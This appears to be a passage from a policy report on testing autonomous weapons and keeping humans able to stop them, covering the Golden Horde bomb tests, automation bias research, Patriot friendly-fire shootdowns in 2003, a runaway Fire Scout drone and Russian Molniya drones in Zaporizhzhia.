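The best-documented range test of a weapon falling back on a preset action took place in December 2020. The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme had modified Small Diameter Bombs, which are guided glide bombs, to communicate and divide targets among themselves. An F-16 released two of them. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the bombs made contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Using rules of engagement loaded by a mission planner, they classed the jammer as a lower-priority target and together identified the two highest-priority targets.

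They hit neither, because an "improper weapon software load" kept the new target locations from reaching the bombs' navigation system. Both bombs struck a preset failsafe location instead. Inside Defense reports that the flight took place on 15 December at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, while *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (McRell, 2021) places the first drop two days earlier at White Sands in New Mexico.

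The fallback worked as intended, since the bombs landed where planners had decided an impact was acceptable. But it was also irreversible, because a glide bomb has no engine and cannot return to the aircraft. Its designers can choose only where it comes down. Empty ground is easy to find on a closed range, but in a war people may have moved onto the chosen spot since the planner picked it.

The fault was in how the software that chose the targets worked with the software that steered the bombs, so a test of the target-choosing software alone would have passed. A bench test of the complete weapon might have caught the error, but only if technicians then loaded the same software version onto the bombs that flew. The plan above therefore includes an old software version among the faults it tests, and requires the munition to block launch when that version is loaded.

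AFRL (2021) reported a successful second flight with four bombs on 19 February 2021 and a final flight with six on 25 May that met all three of its objectives. The results should be counted as three flights with one failure, not 12 trials with two, because one loading error diverted both bombs on the first flight. With so few flights, the record is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 86 per cent, so it is no basis for estimating reliability. The flights did prove that cooperating bombs were possible, which was their purpose.

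Even less is public about the results of more recent armed-drone trials. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a reported Ukrainian test in which drones had full authority to select, strike and kill targets without human oversight. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Flying without a constant live link has become fairly common in Ukraine, according to the journal, so the test stood out for the drones' authority to kill. Even if the account is accurate, a successful strike does not show whether the drones would have held back when they should have. To show that, the developers would have to publish how many flights they jammed, when they cut the link and what the drones were permitted to do afterwards.

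### Testing the person who is supposed to intervene

When the software fails to block an attack, the operator is often the last safeguard. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to evaluate the user's "ability to recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". But the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook describes measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

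The earlier example assumed that an operator takes two seconds to recognise a child in the picture and press the button. Research on drivers gives some idea of whether that is realistic. *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (Green, 2000) reviewed braking studies and concluded that drivers need about 0.7 seconds when they expect the signal and about 1.5 seconds when something surprises them. Those drivers were watching the road and had one well-practised response. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control from an automated car, though nothing forced them to hurry.

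An operator who is watching the dive closely may therefore react within two seconds, but one who is looking at another munition's video may take longer. In the earlier example, a two-second reaction left six usable seconds. A six-second reaction leaves only the first two seconds usable, and an eight-second reaction makes the abort button useless.

People also check a machine less carefully when it is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students watched gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that flagged important events. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students with no aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it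 in about 65 per cent of cases. Trained soldiers may do better than students, but they also work under more stress.

The consequences of these two errors depend on what the operator has to do. If the munition attacks unless someone vetoes it, an inattentive operator lets a wrong attack happen. If it needs approval, the same inattention prevents the attack, and the danger comes from an operator who approves whatever the screen recommends. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the two arrangements in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity in the Supervisory Control of Multiple Simulated Unmanned Air Vehicles*. Twelve people each controlled one, two or four simulated drones, with an aid that was either always right or right 95 per cent of the time. Requiring approval had clear performance advantages over both a veto and full manual control. The sample is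 too small to settle the matter, but the result supports keeping the approval step where there is time for it.

A one-day course on AI could leave operators more trusting of it than before. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a computer or a person. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Testers should therefore measure operators who have had the training that real crews will get.

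A realistic test would have operators supervise munitions for a full shift and insert a civilian into the picture at an unpredictable moment. If this happens in every third dive, operators learn to expect it and react faster than they would in combat. But if it happens only once a shift, testers need 60 shifts without a miss to show that operators miss fewer than 5 per cent of such cases. The share of aborts that take effect before the point of no return is a better pass criterion than the average reaction time, which can be acceptable even when some responses are too slow to prevent a death.

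*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress set a five-second minimum for human decisions in law, with waivers for operational commanders and exclusions for time-critical defence. A driver could brake three times in five seconds, but an operator may need longer to work out whether a truck belongs to an aid agency. A trial of this kind could show how often operators succeed in that time. Testers can also tell the operator to do nothing. Under the abort-by-default rule in Oktenli's June essay for the Modern War Institute, the weapon would then fail the test if it attacked.

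### The cuts at the Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees operational and live-fire tests across the armed forces, issued Manual 5000.101. Six months later, in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The order did not cover the separate Pentagon office for developmental tests, which published its guidebook on autonomous systems that September.

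Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed the delivery of weapons. His argument has some merit. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own operational test agencies, which carry out most of the trials, so the cuts did not end testing. Programmes under the office's oversight must submit their final test plans at least 30 days before a test, which is a long time for a drone maker that changes its software every few weeks. Troops can also die if a delay leaves them without a counter-drone weapon that would have protected them.

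Congress created the office in 1983 because it doubted that the services would judge their own weapons strictly enough. A service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a munition has reasons to accept a generous definition of success, while an outside reviewer can insist on testing difficult conditions, such as a fading link or two faults at once. Much of this is left to the director's discretion. Under Directive 3000.09, new operating states get additional tests only if the director orders them, and the director must approve the test plans of programmes on the oversight list. With half the staff, the office has less time to read those plans and to notice that a software update has changed when a weapon may fire.

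The office could partly make up for this by automating its checks. If every programme had to submit a log of the permission state from each trial, a short script could search thousands of logs for moments when a weapon was both degraded and able to attack. Reviewers would then have to read only the cases it found. Manual 5000.101 already contains an instruction for testers to automate as much as they can, but it would first need a rule making these logs compulsory.

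## What accidents and combat use reveal

Armed forces publish few results from tests of armed drones, so much of the public evidence on how barriers fail comes from accident reports and recovered wreckage. The cases below range from a weapon whose crew had to approve every shot to a drone with no radio.

| Case | What had degraded | What the system was set to do | Could anyone still stop it? | What failed |
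|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, March 2003 | The aircraft's transponder; the battery's contact with headquarters | Wait for the crew to approve a launch | Yes, for about a minute before launch | The identification check, then the crew's judgment |
| Patriot and F/A-18, April 2003 | The radar picture, which showed a missile that did not exist | Fire as soon as a launcher was ready | Yes, by leaving the launchers on standby or aborting in flight | The standby setting |
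| Fire Scout, August 2010 | The control link | Return to base | Yes, from a second ground station | The return program |
| Molniya drone, July 2026 | Nothing known; it had no control link to lose | Fly to a petrol station and, investigators believe, pick a target there | Not by radio after launch | Navigation around a building |

### The Tornado over Kuwait

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, including a faulty transponder. The battery sent an encrypted query and received no reply. A reply would have prevented the attack. The fault was probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the crew had no reason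 to follow the procedure for aircraft without a transponder. All coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded.

The Patriot's software classified the silent aircraft partly by its flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, covered the many types available worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq. The aircraft, a Tornado coming in to land, met those criteria, so the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile heading straight for the battery.

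*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) reports that the battery was in a mode that required a person to approve each engagement. The crew had about a minute to decide, the same as the ship's crew in the earlier example, and approved the wrong target. They had little information beyond what was on the screen. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. British investigators call this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

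Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may die, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. The approval step failed even though the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to American investigators cited in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story.

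### An order to get ready that fired a missile

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire. Hawley (2017) describes what followed in *Patriot Wars*. He is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of its operators after the shootdowns.

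On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a shot, but he either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley says the interceptor's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none and picked up the jet instead. Scharre treats this only as a possible explanation and reports that Army investigators never established why the interceptor turned towards the aircraft.

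Standby was serving as an interlock, and the order to bring the launcher to ready removed it while permission to fire was still stored in the engagement mode. The small model of the munition had a similar fault: a routine step enabled release because an old approval was still in memory. Bringing a launcher to ready is normally reversible, since an operator can return it to standby. In automatic mode, with a threat on the screen, the order to go to ready amounted to an order to fire. A warning on the director's display that "ready" would cause an immediate launch might have prevented the accident.

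The one remaining barrier was the operators' ability to abort a Patriot interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. Aborting helps only if someone learns of the mistake before impact, and everyone in the chain of command was looking at the same false track.

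Patriot's designers adapted the engagement logic for its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles, for which speed mattered more than avoiding mistakes. The Army's first guidance for Patriot told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army became more confident in the mode after crews used it to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft did little to reduce that confidence.

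### Changes to Patriot after the shootdowns

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence and required its specific approval for every launch. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a unit to get approval, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. The restriction caused no deaths because there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017.

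The automation had been useful until then. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas. It counted eight of the engagements as successes and one as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Requiring outside approval for every shot could have prevented both shootdowns, but it could also have let some of those missiles through.

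The board proposed giving operators more oversight and control of major actions, fixing the identification system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. British commanders recommended checking each aircraft's transponder by radio after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The Army added oversight to its chain of approval and began teaching crews how to question the software's classifications.

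Scharre and Hawley disagree about whether these changes were enough. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems in Patriot and its training. A year later, Hawley wrote that the Army had not fully corrected many of them and that training had not become substantially longer. He had warned the Army about automation in a 1992 paper, so he has some stake in the argument, but he also knew the crews and their training first-hand. In his view, an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is set to.

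### Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties

Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends on the denominator. Two of its 11 engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 sorties. The first rate is high because there were few enemy missiles and many friendly flights.

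To bring the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft down to 1 per cent, with nine real missiles, the expected number of mistaken shootdowns would have to fall from 2 to about 0.09:

0.09 / (9 + 0.09) ≈ 1 per cent

That is one shootdown in about 450,000 sorties, less than a twentieth of the actual rate. Either rate would be hard to detect in tests. If a mistaken shot occurs once in 20,500 flights, a trial with 300 friendly flights has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of producing one. The sortie count is a rough measure of exposure, because some aircraft never came near a Patriot and others crossed the coverage of several batteries.

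Few cases allow even this much calculation. Investigators can show from one accident that a failure is possible and how it happened, but to estimate how often it happens, they would also need the number of similar situations that ended safely. Armed forces rarely publish the occasions when a crew rejected a false track or an interlock stopped a launch. Reports on failures can also take a long time to appear. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the findings on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to come out because the head of US Central Command wanted them reviewed.

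### A Fire Scout that did not turn back

Protective actions can fail too. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said a program should have made it return and land immediately. Instead it flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around the capital.

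The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, FlightGlobal reports. This took about half an hour, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters nearly sent to intercept runaway drone that veered off course*. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* puts the aircraft about 40 miles from Washington. If it covered the 23 miles in that half hour, it averaged 46 miles an hour and would have needed about 50 more minutes to fly straight to the city. On that estimate, the operators had far more time than the seconds available during a munition's dive.

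The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" and restricted further flights. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an unfortunate action by a user contributed. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) attributes the loss of contact to a flaw in the software's logic. Engadget's account is not fully reliable, since it says the helicopter was programmed to circle, which contradicts the Navy. But if it is right about the cause, one flaw may have both cut the link and disabled the helicopter's response to losing it. Testers would not find such a flaw by jamming the radio while the software is working properly. They would also have to inject software faults and check whether the aircraft still turns for home.

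The second ground station worked because it gave the operators another way to reach the aircraft. Without it, the only option left might have been to shoot the helicopter down. Engadget describes a similar incident in September 2009, when the US Air Force had to shoot down one of its own MQ-9 Reapers in Afghanistan. Shooting down an uncontrolled aircraft is a protective action that does not depend on the aircraft's software, but it is irreversible. It also requires another weapon within reach, so it is nearly useless against a munition 12 seconds from impact.

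### Drones that keep steering after the link fails

Jamming in Ukraine has made losing the radio link an ordinary part of a drone attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small drone flying at 30 metres per second loses its link 300 metres from a parked armoured vehicle, or ten seconds away. If it only holds its heading, a crosswind of 5 metres per second could push it as much as 50 metres off course. Terminal guidance prevents this by comparing successive camera images and steering to keep the selected vehicle in the centre of the image.

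In this arrangement a person chose the vehicle, and the software only follows it. For ten seconds nobody can call off the attack, even if the situation around the vehicle changes or the tracker switches to another object. A drone that looks for its own target after losing the link adds a further risk, because no person has seen the object it attacks. The lost-communications clause in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 distinguished between these two kinds of drone.

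Most known combat use has stayed on the permitted side of that line. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an August summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that machine vision had been used on a large scale only to lock onto targets that an operator had already chosen. Outlook India describes new Ukrainian interceptors that work in a similar way. The operator selects an incoming Shahed-type attack drone and orders the engagement, and the interceptor then does much of the rest itself. A wrong choice usually does less harm there because the intended targets have nobody aboard, although a crewed aircraft nearby would change that.

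Outsiders can rarely tell from hardware alone which arrangement a drone uses. The same camera and small computer can follow a vehicle that an operator marked, match the ground below to stored maps, or search for anything that resembles a tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian investigators have linked one cheap computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, to four families of Russian weapons, including a cruise missile. Investigators also need the software and mission settings to establish who chose the target.

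### The military case for finishing the attack

If losing the link always ended an attack, an enemy could protect any position with a jammer. Armies would put their best jammers around their artillery, air defences and headquarters, the targets that matter most to the other side. Soldiers would then die from shells fired by guns that their own drones had identified and almost reached. The operator in the example had already made the decision that the law and most military policies require a person to make, and the jamming is not evidence that the decision was wrong.

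Breaking off an attack also carries risks. Many cheap attack drones cannot land with their warheads aboard, and one that turns away without a control link may run out of power over a village. Continuing towards a vehicle that a person examined seconds earlier can be more predictable. If jamming makes drones useless, commanders may turn to artillery shells, which are often less accurate and also cannot be recalled.

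Removing the link altogether has further advantages. Signal detectors cannot find a drone that transmits nothing, and an operator who does not have to transmit is harder to locate. Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) lists less reliance on human operators, faster decisions and fewer human errors in identifying targets among the possible benefits. These benefits matter to an army that has more drones than trained pilots. A drone that recognised military vehicles more reliably than a tired operator could also spare civilians.

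The case is strongest when a person has chosen the object and only seconds remain. It weakens as the time without contact grows, because the operator's judgment becomes less relevant, as the earlier calculation about civilian arrivals showed. When a drone searches by itself, no person has already chosen the target, so the case depends on whether its software recognises lawful targets well enough. Combat has provided little public evidence that it does. The Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using AI-driven drones at scale as of early June 2025. Published hit rates would settle the question only if they came with the number of flights, the strength of the jamming and the number of wrong targets hit.

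### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times based its account on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and forensic specialists who had examined wreckage. They identified the drones as Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing aircraft that Russia mass-produces.

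Meduza reports that the recovered drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and that the group of about six that included the fatal drone transmitted nothing. The drones carried Jetson Orin computers. One computer held unencrypted terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on its programmed course, and code that Ukrainian experts said listed the kinds of objects it would attack. The experts concluded that people had sent the drones to the station and that the software was meant to choose a target there, probably propane tanks.

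The evidence best supports the claim that no operator controlled the drones during their final approach. A drone without an antenna cannot receive radio commands, and the whole group sent no signals, which is consistent with that claim. Neither fact shows that software chose a target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would also have no antenna and send no signals. The conclusion that software chose a target depends on the code and the Ukrainian experts' reading of it, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that conclusion.

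The link between the recovered hardware and the deaths is also weaker than some headlines suggest. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other drones of this type, and Nvidia confirmed that it made the computers in the photographs. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, although officials described its computer. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*, a Romanian report from the same month, says another Molniya without a radio link had a different computer, the FlyCore FC-202. Russia may have built more than one version, or somebody may have misidentified the part.

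Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told The New York Times that nobody had previously documented a Russian drone killing civilians while choosing its own target. Her description fits only if this drone was choosing its own target, and even then the choice may not have caused the deaths. According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A drone with fixed coordinates could have struck the same wall. An operator with a working video link might have seen the building and steered away, so the lack of a video link is more clearly connected to the deaths than the software's choice of a propane tank as its target. People also chose to send armed drones to a petrol station beside housing.

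Russia's forces probably could not call off the attack after launch, even without jamming or a failed lost-link setting. From then on, only the drone's own software could have broken off the attack, and the published findings do not establish whether it had any rule for doing so. Some Russian AI drones in these attacks came down largely intact without exploding. Their condition alone does not show whether the software withheld the attack or the fuze was faulty, so an outsider could easily mistake a drone whose software had stopped the attack for a dud.

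Ukraine is developing similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian forces had tested a system that selects its own targets, using it to attack fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that no deaths from those attacks are known. Fedorov also said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence ministry, said both armies were in the early stages of testing automatic target selection in combat, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*.

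Defenders of Zaporizhzhia cannot jam a drone that has no radio link, so they have put up about 240 miles (nearly 390 kilometres) of netting. They have also propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheeting may protect the tanks, but a drone that finds no target still carries a live warhead, and Russia has not published the settings that determine where it comes down.
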